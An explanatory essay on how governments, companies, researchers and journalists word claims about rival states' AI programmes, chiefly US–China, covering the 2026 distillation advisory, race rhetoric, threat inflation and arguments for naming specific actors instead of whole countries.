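# How to talk about foreign AI programmes: norms for claims about rival states' intentions and capabilities

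## Claims about foreign AI programmes and why their wording is disputed

Governments, AI companies, research institutes and journalists regularly make public claims about what other countries are doing with artificial intelligence (AI) and what they want from it. Most such claims in English concern China. Officials cite them when they restrict trade, raise defence spending or decide how strictly to regulate AI companies at home. Outsiders can check few of them, because the evidence is often in company records or classified files. People who work on AI safety and AI policy disagree about how to word such claims and when to make them.

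In September 2026, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) published a joint advisory with two other agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The advisory's title was *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can copy some of the other model's abilities. The agencies wrote that six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

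That accusation combines three claims. The first is a capability claim, a statement about what a foreign government, company or model can do now or soon. Here, the agencies say distillation gives the Chinese companies "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and cheaper training. The second is an intent claim, a statement about what a foreign government or company is trying to achieve, in this case to close the gap with the best American models. The third is an attribution, a judgement of who carried out an act and whether a state ordered it, tolerated it or knew nothing of it.

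Each claim needs its own evidence. Account records can show that someone sent millions of requests, and investigators can sometimes tie the accounts to a company. But the capability claim is about how long that company would have needed without the answers, which the records cannot show. In the published details, NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so either the dates or the list needs correcting. On intent, the agencies' claim that there is a strategy is a plausible inference from the "sheer scale" of the activity. Their attribution to the state is the most cautious of the three claims. They say only that the government likely knows what its companies are doing, and even if it does, it has not necessarily told them to do it.

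### Who makes such claims, and who relies on them

The agencies repeated, with more detail and authority, what AI companies had already alleged. In February 2026 OpenAI warned US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to replicate the performance of its models, and Anthropic reported "industrial-scale campaigns" by DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories. In April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a similar accusation in a memo to government agencies. Global News' *White House accuses China of theft of AI technology ahead of summit* (2026) quotes him as blaming "foreign entities, principally based in China".

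When journalists reported on the memo, their headlines named different culprits. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) accused the country of spying, while the news agency AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) described companies exploiting American products. Eadicicco's CNN report, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign* (2026), kept close to Kratsios's phrase in its text but dropped it from the headline. Think tanks make similar choices. The agencies had written of "China-based" companies, but the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organisation, called its publication on the subject *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026).

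Safety researchers also make opposing claims about China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a widely read 2024 essay that the Chinese Communist Party would come to recognise the importance of advanced AI, and he wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) judges that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Both are claims about intent, but Aschenbrenner's concerns the future and the paper's concerns the present.

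Lawmakers rely on these claims. On 22 April 2026, the day before Kratsios released his memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill on model copying. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the bill would require assessments of such attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. A sanctions list has to name specific targets, so "China" is too vague for that purpose. AI companies also rely on the claims. The three agencies asked them to watch for suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive.

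### The terms of the debate

Much of the dispute concerns the race narrative, which holds that states, usually the United States and China, are competing to reach advanced AI first and that the winner will gain lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This narrative claims much more than that American and Chinese companies compete, because it assumes the competition has an end point and a reward for getting there first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race. Their main reason is that AI has uses across the whole economy and is not a specific weapon, though they accept that a race in military applications could be part of the competition.

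The goal in an AI race is usually said to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A single system that could replace a good lawyer, a good programmer and a good biologist might qualify. Experts define AGI differently. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), each contributor chose a definition, and most required human-level performance, breadth across tasks and some autonomy. Superintelligence is a more advanced level of AI, far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The choice of definition affects claims about intent, because a government that funds chatbots and factory robots may be pursuing AGI under a loose definition but not under a strict one.

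The prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. In one example from the literature, a state's AI could locate all of a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, and so neutralise the rival's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would make this possible. He argues that no state could test such a strike in real conditions beforehand, and that the defender could use decoys, unpredictable movements and other ways of delivering nuclear weapons.

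Fear of such an advantage can produce a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Chip policy is a modest example, since each government can call its own part defensive. US officials restrict China's access to advanced AI chips to protect an American lead. Asia Times (2026) reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that by November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing a "paucity of orders" from China for the best chip it could still buy under licence, because Chinese firms were building their own.

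Threat inflation means presenting a threat as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article critical of the race narrative, describes a likely case. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", named after the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Whether a speaker inflated a threat depends on the evidence they had at the time, not on whether the threat later proved real.

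### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 dialogue

- **2017:** China's State Council released its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to this year.
- **2021:** The US National Security Commission on AI, under the chairmanship of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It called for more research funding, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.
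- **October 2022:** The Biden administration imposed broad export controls, legal limits on selling goods abroad, on advanced chips and the machines that make them.
- **2024:** The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that reports to Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.
- **2025:** The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by placing the United States in a race for global dominance in AI.
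- **September 2026:** Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to an official dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a channel for alerting each other to incidents.

Even the agreement of September 2026 has two wordings. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council announcing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, but a reader who knew only the technical sense might wrongly conclude that China had agreed to talks specifically about machines far beyond human ability.

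After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses the technology. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Bessent may well have reported it accurately, but his account is weaker evidence of Chinese intentions than a joint written statement would be.

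### Overstating a rival and understating one

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

A government that overestimates its rival may start racing when nobody else is. Rendall and colleagues argue that states striving to reach AGI first would neglect safety, and that a race could end in war or in the loss of human control over AI. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. If they think a rival is close to being able to disarm them in a single strike, they may attack first, even if such a strike is technically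 impossible. Overstated claims are also hard to detect in hindsight, because the rival may respond to them by starting the programme they described.

A government that underrates its rival risks losing secrets, markets or military position before it reacts. Opponents of racing acknowledge this risk. Rendall and colleagues count being overtaken by a rival among their three dangers. If the US agencies are right about distillation, an American company that ignored the reports would keep paying for research that its competitors copied cheaply. Bessent told CNBC that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. Researchers who keep quiet about a real hostile act also leave others to describe it, and those people may be less careful with the evidence.

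A single statement can contain both errors. The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of model development at the Chinese companies. If that is wrong, they have overstated the copying and understated what Chinese engineers can do unaided. An official who believed them would expect the American lead to recover once US companies blocked the accounts. Kratsios came close to this view in April, when he argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

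Chinese officials and commentators face the same problem when they talk about the United States. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce made a sweeping claim about intent, calling the September advisory further evidence of American "technological hegemony" and of the pursuit of a monopoly over computing power, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Asia Times reported that state media and commentators said the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai attributed the American campaign against distillation to "deeper U.S. unease" about China's progress. These claims assume that the United States has one purpose, but Bessent had openly disagreed with the Commerce Secretary, Howard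 Lutnick, over chip restrictions. American companies also disagree, as Anthropic has called for tighter export controls while the chipmaker Nvidia has called the controls "misguided".

The best way to avoid these errors depends partly on disputed facts, such as what China's government is trying to do and how audiences react to warnings about it. Advocates of restraint ask speakers to stop calling AI development a race and to make no claims about a rival's aims that they cannot support, because such talk can help cause a race. Others would accuse the company, agency or person responsible, and would accuse a government only when the evidence supports it. Defenders of plain warnings answer that some threats do come from rival states, and that the public and its representatives need clear, early warnings about them, even while the evidence is incomplete.

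## The case for restraint in talk of an AI race

Advocates of restraint hold that talk of an AI race does harm even when no race exists. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), two University of Cambridge researchers, gave an early version of this view in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They wrote the paper in November 2017, the year of China's national AI plan. In their account, race talk partly reflected real changes, because companies were competing for a small pool of skilled researchers and governments were announcing ambitious national goals.

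### Harm from talk and harm from racing

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the race narrative from an actual competitive race and assess the risks of each. They warn that developers could cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict could become more likely. In an actual race, the competition itself creates these dangers. For example, a company that spends six months testing a model loses six months to a rival that skips the tests.

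Talk of an AI race can do damage even when there is no race. A laboratory director who wrongly thinks a foreign rival is weeks behind may cancel safety tests. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an evaluation of ethics guidelines that draws on Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes how developers come to see ethical considerations as impediments and drop them, while the public comes to see AI research as a fierce competition when it could be a shared global project. According to the paper, cooperation and dialogue between research groups suffer whether the race is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". Better information would restore the director's tests, but it would not help a company whose rivals really are about to overtake it.

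Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also gave the research community a role in responding to these risks, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would "foster collaboration and responsible progress". Researchers have some influence over these descriptions because journalists and officials rely on them for many claims about what AI systems can do.

Other writers have proposed alternatives to the race framing. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* makes the most ambitious proposal, which is to present AI as a worldwide effort to build safe and beneficial systems. This would require people to stop dividing researchers into "us" and "them". A more modest proposal in Lawfare accepts that American superiority in AI can bring some benefits, but rejects a definition of leadership based on "brute capability alone". It asks governments to weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules as they would for any other technology.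 An American official could adopt this second framing without giving up the aim of national advantage. Rendall and colleagues suggest that both governments have common ground because no state has an interest in its rival losing control of a superintelligence.

### How a claim of a race could come true

Some fear that claims of an AI race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Such claims in one country would create pressure to move faster, and the rival would notice and speed up in response. People in the first country would then cite that response as proof that they were right. He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, reviewed academic and policy writing and found that critics describe the narrative as self-reinforcing. An anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) also warns that the framing's power does not depend mainly on its accuracy.

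The opening claims are on the public record. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, points out that the American AI Action Plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win.

Politicians also cite the race as a reason to move faster. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" by saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites him as an example of what it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and companies use the language of national security to oppose rules on AI. It is harder to show that such arguments change decisions. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on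 AI, and DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said that R1 showed Trump had been right, according to Transformer. But R1 can hardly have caused a decision made on the day of its release, so Sacks was using the race to defend a choice Trump had already made.

There is little evidence that people in China notice American race talk or that it affects their debates. The most specific example comes from Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, who was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the Trump administration published its Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting pointed to the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, and the participant may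 have had reasons to blame Washington. Still, it suggests that race talk could plausibly do harm by causing Chinese advocates of caution to lose arguments at home, even if China's leaders never decided to race because of an American document.

Claims about how a rival will respond to talk of a race rest mostly on argument. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, contends that an us-versus-them framing wins government support for AI in the United States but also gives China a reason to join a risky arms race. Rendall and colleagues cite her when they write that China "may feel compelled" to race if the narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* draws on the space race, in which the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly tried to outdo each other. An effort that looks worthwhile in isolation can turn out to be a mistake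 once the rival reacts. The comparison is imperfect, because both sides could see a satellite or a Moon landing, while much AI research happens inside companies. Words may therefore have more influence in AI, since a government that cannot see its rival's progress has to rely more on what the rival says.

China may also be responding to American actions more than to American words. Export controls on chips would hurt Chinese companies even if no American official had spoken of a race. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, attributes the rivalry to the difficulty foreign governments have in telling the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. A data centre that trains a medical chatbot could also train a system for planning missile strikes. If Kot is right, Beijing would have reason to worry about large American data centres even if Washington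 described them in restrained terms, so restraint in speech would remove only part of the pressure.

People could then mistake the response for proof of a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that there is currently no real race between the United States and China, but goes on to list "signs of interest" from the two governments, including a Chinese investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics. The paper does not say that the investment proves a race, and a government might spend the same money only to make its factories more productive. But a reader who already believed in a race could easily count it as evidence.

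Showing that the prophecy had fulfilled itself would require something like a Chinese policy document that justified a superintelligence programme by citing American talk of a race. Rendall and colleagues do not claim to have one. The mechanism is therefore a reasonable warning about what could happen, with some evidence for its early steps, but that evidence is not enough to support citing it as an explanation of what China has already done.

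### Ó hÉigeartaigh's "dangerous fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a chapter in a 2026 book on AI. The chapter goes further than the 2018 paper, which had allowed that race talk reflected some real changes. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote from an earlier version, he argues that the US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes. He finds that the strong version of the story comes almost entirely from the West and does not match how China describes or develops AI, though this finding depends on a disputed reading of Chinese policy. He also points out that many who tell the story stand to gain from it through investment or looser regulation.

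Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it plausible that AI will at some point allow whoever is ahead to keep the lead indefinitely and turn it into lasting global power. He uses the word "fiction" for the claim that two states are already competing for that prize. He thinks this story is dangerous partly because the prize could exist. If leaders come to believe that AI is too powerful for a rival to have, they gain a reason to put speed ahead of safety.

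Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries that people mean different things by "the AI race". Some want their country to reach superintelligence first and hold a permanent advantage, while others regard superintelligence as a fantasy but want to stay ahead in an important ordinary technology. Both groups can support the same policies, so a government could end up racing towards superintelligence even though many of its officials never took the idea seriously. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision makers had held very different ideas of what the weapons could do.

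This creates a difficulty for safety researchers, because a warning about the power of superintelligence also describes what the winner of a race would gain. Amadori and colleagues divide expert opinion into several camps. One expects the first developer of superintelligence to dominate everyone else, and another expects humanity to lose control of it. These two camps largely agree on how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree on whether anyone could control it. An official who hears only that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful may conclude that his country should build it first. To avoid this, researchers have to explain the danger of losing control whenever they describe the power.

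### Why a provoked race would be dangerous

Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the race story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and offer their own evidence that no race to superintelligence has begun. Neither the United States nor China has imposed the level of secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if the government believed the winner would dominate the world. They qualify their judgement about China, saying it is not racing "at any rate in public". This qualification is important because a secret programme would look the same from outside.

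Much of their paper explains how a race could lead to war or to a loss of control over AI. Governments cannot measure a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles, so each side might go into a crisis believing it would win. A state that was falling behind might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the new danger. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a race would leave less time for research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. A race would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together on safety. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red": officials who regard defeat as the worst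 outcome might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

Some people see the same danger as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should do so because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country a year ahead could spend some of that year on safety, then lead the creation of an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues answer that the plan depends on several unlikely events. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The United States would then have to pressure China into accepting its rules, or disarm it without unacceptable harm. The American government would also have to care enough about safety to give up part of its lead, but the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. The September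 2026 agreement to discuss AI risks with China slightly weakens this last point, but holding talks is a much smaller concession than slowing down.

### Three norms for speakers

These arguments lead to three practical norms. One is to avoid saying that a race is under way, or inevitable, without evidence. *Against racing to AGI* is a model for this. It acknowledges that the rhetoric has shifted and that some people think a race has started, then states its own view that none has. Speakers can still say that American and Chinese companies compete for customers, or that both countries' armed forces are buying drones, as long as they do not present this as proof of a contest for superintelligence.

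Claims that an AI race is inevitable are harmful because they make any attempt to prevent one look pointless. Rendall and colleagues quote the political scientist Graham Allison, who wrote that AI would be at the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen". Thucydides, an ancient Greek historian, attributed a great war to the rise of one power and the fear this caused in another. An official who accepts Allison's comparison has little reason to seek an agreement.

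Another norm is to mention cooperation between rivals as much as competition. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think states could share solutions to the alignment problem in the same way, and that doing so would also show that they want to avoid a race. But a strict rule of equal space could mislead readers, so the norm is sounder as a rule against leaving cooperation out. An article on US-China relations in AI should mention the September dialogue, but if it gave the dialogue as much room as years of export controls, readers would overestimate how much the two governments cooperate.

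The last norm is to avoid war metaphors. According to Transformer, the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Wars have enemies, and defeat can mean conquest, so the metaphor suggests very high stakes without any argument for them.

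Even the milder word "race" implies that the fastest competitor wins. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, disputed this in a 2023 TIME article titled "AI is not an arms race". *AI as a Trojan horse race* argues by analogy that even if chess champions are playing chess as hard as they can, the event is not really a chess tournament if all the prizes are for checkers. Similarly, companies and governments may hurry towards advanced AI although hurrying is not clearly good even for them, since a system that escapes control would harm the winner too.

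The race metaphor is hard to give up completely. Rendall and colleagues use "AI Race" in their own title and close by warning that AI itself could win the race. They mean a race that might happen, but someone who reads only the title could take it as another report that the race has begun.

### Would restraint leave the field to others?

Critics can object that careful speakers would lose influence to careless ones. Speaking to Transformer, Samm Sacks described the temptation: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". A researcher who refuses to do so gives up a useful political tool, and those who call for cooperation can be attacked for it. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI regulation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project,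 an advocacy group funded by Meta, said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

Rendall and colleagues describe a "unilateralist's curse" in AI development, in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. Speech may work the same way. Chinese newspapers will probably quote the one senator who demands victory in an AI war, even if the other 99 avoid such talk.

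The main reply is that researchers can show restraint and still speak out. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to respond to race rhetoric, which requires joining the debate. The norms limit what people claim without evidence, not how often or how forcefully they speak. Ó hÉigeartaigh used a blunt claim about who is racing as a headline: *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

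The objection also resembles the case for racing. Grace describes the worry that if "we" do not sprint ahead, "someone less responsible will". A speaker who exaggerates a threat because others would exaggerate it more reasons the same way, and if everyone did so, no careful speakers would be left. Researchers have good reason to accept this reply, because their influence depends on being right over many years. It is less persuasive to a politician who needs to win a vote next week. The criticism of Sanders suggests that restraint has a real drawback, and the replies do not remove it.

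### Would companies race anyway?

The other objection is that competition between companies drives the race. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still want to release the best model even if politicians stopped talking about China. As early as 2019, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* judged that an AI race had "long since established itself" in practice, though it criticised the rhetoric.

Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts much of this. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he writes that the existing race to AGI is between companies based mainly in the United States. But he would draw a different lesson from it. A government can regulate companies in its own territory. It could require every American developer to pass the same safety tests before release, so that no American company would lose ground to another by running them. Rendall and colleagues note that a race to the bottom between sovereign states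 is much harder to control. Talk of a race with China therefore matters even if it does not make companies move faster, because they and their allies can use it, as Cruz did, to argue against rules that could slow them all down.

This reply is weaker where foreign companies are close behind. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, according to Transformer, and an American testing law would not bind them in China. If American companies are well ahead, Congress can impose a few months of testing at little risk. If they are not, Congress needs either an agreement with Beijing or a willingness to lose some ground. To know which is the case, it needs accurate information about Chinese capabilities.

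## The case for naming the actor rather than the country

When members of Congress hear that "China" is catching up in AI, they have to guess who is catching up. It might be Alibaba with a better chatbot or the Chinese armed forces with a better targeting system, and they would respond to these differently. In *Careless talk on US-China AI competition?*, Sourbut (2023) argues that writers should name the people and organisations they mean. Sourbut, then an AI safety researcher, first wrote the piece as an email to the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, about an item on chips in its August 2023 newsletter. He published the email with a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), where many people who work on AI risk discuss policy.

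Sourbut mainly argues that when a country is the subject of a verb, readers usually take it to mean the government or the armed forces. The sentence then suggests one agent with one plan, even if the writer is only summing up the separate acts of many people. He also notes that the division between "the US" and "China" already carries "emotional and political baggage". Readers can therefore infer hostility even from neutral wording. Someone who reads that China is buying chips may picture a rival arming itself, when the buyer is a company that runs a video app.

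### One sentence about chips

The sentence Sourbut objected to still appears in the copy of the newsletter *AISN #19* on the website LessWrong. It begins "China has made several efforts to preserve their chip access" and gives three examples: smuggling, buying chips just under the American performance limit, and investing in a domestic chip industry. Sourbut called it false and asked, "Who is this 'China'?"

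Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #19* reports that the smuggled chips came from vendors in China, who typically had only small quantities and charged about twice the recommended price. They said they had bought the chips second-hand from American purchasers, or from Nvidia through companies based outside China. The vendors were traders making a profit, and the newsletter does not connect them to the Chinese government, although a state laboratory could have been among their customers.

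The legal purchases began when Nvidia, an American company, designed a chip to fall just below the limit. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent ordered $5 billion worth of it. Those orders complied with US export rules, yet the newsletter listed them beside a crime as part of the same effort.

The buyers were not obviously acting together either. Sourbut argues that companies compete for scarce chips mainly with their direct rivals, so Google cares more about Microsoft's supply than about Alibaba's. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the researcher Sihao Huang said he would bet that the average engineer at Google DeepMind thinks about OpenAI and Anthropic, not Baidu. But he added that Chinese engineers see themselves as trying to catch up in a race, so their sense of national rivalry may be stronger.

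Investment in chipmaking is the activity most accurately attributed to the Chinese state. Stephen Clare, commenting on Sourbut's post, cited public subsidies for Chinese semiconductor companies that could reach $150 billion.

Sourbut tried out several meanings of "China" to see whether any of them made the sentence true. Each would need different evidence:

| Who "China" is | What the sentence would mean | What would support it |
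|---|---|---|
| The government | Officials carried out or ordered all three activities | Orders, payments or other links between officials and the smugglers and buyers |
| The government, as a future beneficiary | Officials allowed or encouraged the activities because they expect to take over the results | Signs that officials knew and approved, plus a separate case that a takeover is likely |
| The economy as a whole | More chips reached users in China | Sales and import figures, plus a reason why the total matters to other countries |
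| People and organisations in China | Many buyers, traders and investors acted, each for their own reasons | Company orders and traders' accounts |
| The government or military, as others see it | Observers believe that officials are behind the activities | Statements or surveys that show this belief |
| The government, in response to the US | Officials justified each activity as an answer to American provocation | Public statements that give this justification |

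He thinks "people and organisations in China" comes closest to the truth, and he calls the reading in which the government did everything "baldly false". The newsletter's facts support a slightly weaker verdict. They give no evidence that officials organised the smuggling or the purchases, but they do not rule it out, and the government certainly did invest in chipmaking. A sentence that keeps to those facts is only nine words longer than the original:

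Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent have ordered $5 billion worth of a chip that Nvidia designed to stay within US limits. Traders in China are selling small numbers of smuggled chips, and the Chinese government is subsidising domestic chipmakers.

### The newsletter's correction

Aidan O'Gara replied for the newsletter the day after the post appeared. He agreed that the sentence had used "China" ambiguously and replaced it. The new text opens with Nvidia designing its chip and then reports that "other chips have been smuggled into China". He also cut a line about the two countries having competed for chips for years. He wrote that the newsletter would still comment on how the United States and China compete but would avoid recommending a race. Sourbut called the reply "exemplary".

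The correction was quick and generous, but incomplete. The new sentence about smuggling does not identify the smugglers. The correction also dropped state investment in Chinese chipmaking, the activity most clearly linked to the government. The copy on LessWrong kept the old wording, so readers there will not see the correction. A later issue, Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #24*, is more exact and credits "the Chinese government" with passing several laws on AI, though this was an easier case because only a government can pass laws.

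### A rule for summaries

Sourbut accepts that every summary leaves things out, but his rule is to be "extra wary" of summaries that happen to group people along an existing divide between "us" and "them". Much of what writers read sorts the world this way, so the grouping feels natural even when it is wrong. Such mistakes also do more harm than most, because they strengthen the same habit in other people. He adds that writers should be suspicious of phrases that come to them too easily.

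One way to apply the rule is to write a similar sentence about America. Using facts from the same newsletter, one could write that America made several efforts to supply China with AI technology, including designing chips just under the legal limit, reselling restricted chips and moving investments into a separate Chinese firm. Nvidia, various chip owners and the investment company Sequoia Capital did these things while the US government was trying to limit China's access to the technology. American readers would see at once that "America" is the wrong subject. Clare observed that readers of the EA Forum know how much agencies, parties and factions argue over US policy, but are less likely to imagine the same when they read about China.

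Later that month Sourbut made the same complaint to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had written about proposals to pause AI development. Alexander described a case in which "the West" was about to create dangerous AI and China was two years behind, so the ideal pause would last just under two years. Sourbut objected that companies were developing the technology and that governments had so far not been directing it. He also argued that the pause should last at least until the AI was no longer dangerous. Alexander was partly paraphrasing other people's views, as Sourbut acknowledged, but the example shows how easily people can overlook the option of a longer pause when they describe AI development as a race between two sides.

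A commenter on the EA Forum post *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower* compared loose talk of a US-China race to loose talk of "capitalism", a word people use for many different things.

### How readers received the post

Clare agreed with Sourbut about the word "China" but rejected his claim that nations were "not currently meaningful players" in AI. He wrote that governments had imposed export controls, paid large subsidies and shaped the chip industry from the start. The US military and space programme provided much of the early demand for semiconductors. Taiwan's government invited Morris Chang to found TSMC, now the world's leading chipmaker, and provided half of its initial funding.

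Sourbut replied that he had meant the narrower claim that governments had made a few large economic interventions but had not steered AI development as they had steered the space race or the building of nuclear weapons. This claim is easier to defend than his original wording, but Clare's examples still show that an accurate account sometimes has to name a government as well as a company.

Ben Millwood, another commenter, tried to explain why people group companies by country, without endorsing the habit. American companies share courts, a language and a business culture, so they seem more likely to cooperate with each other than with Tencent. He also suspected a psychological reason, which is that American voters have a small say over their own government, and through it over American companies, but feel they have none over Chinese ones. Sourbut replied that the practical barriers were lower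 than people assumed. He thought an internet company where he once worked had done more business with Chinese organisations than with its American competitors. That is only one company, but he also cited the chip trade, which depended on Americans and Chinese working together.

In a later review of his own post, Sourbut called it hasty but stood by its message. He wrote that cooperation between rival countries was realistic, and cited the Bletchley Declaration of late 2023. In it, the United States, China and many other countries affirmed that developers of advanced AI have a strong responsibility for safety. A writer can reasonably say that "China" signed the declaration, because a government signs such a document on behalf of its country.

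Another reviewer gave Sourbut credit for spotting the problem before American rhetoric about China intensified. The reviewer restated the lesson of the chip example as being that some companies in China had got round the restrictions and the Chinese government probably had nothing to do with it. The claim about the government goes too far, because a lack of evidence that officials were involved doesn't show that they weren't. A writer who replaces "China" with "some companies" can unintentionally imply that the government played no part.

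### How China specialists read and write

Specialists on Chinese technology policy, who can read the original documents, follow a similar practice. Graham Webster leads DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and explains Chinese policy. In Stanford FSI's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, he says that people in Washington often treat Chinese technology policy as a secret, although anyone who reads Chinese can find much of it in public sources. He thinks phrases such as "AI arms race" can usefully frame debate, but that using them tends to prejudge how a huge number of separate developments will turn out.

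Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, relies even more on Chinese sources. Ding bets that Chinese people writing in Chinese know the most about many questions in Chinese AI, so he translates articles and documents from government departments, think tanks and the media. Webster later said in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* that translation had become a little less important to DigiChina, which now also publishes in-depth reports on particular subjects.

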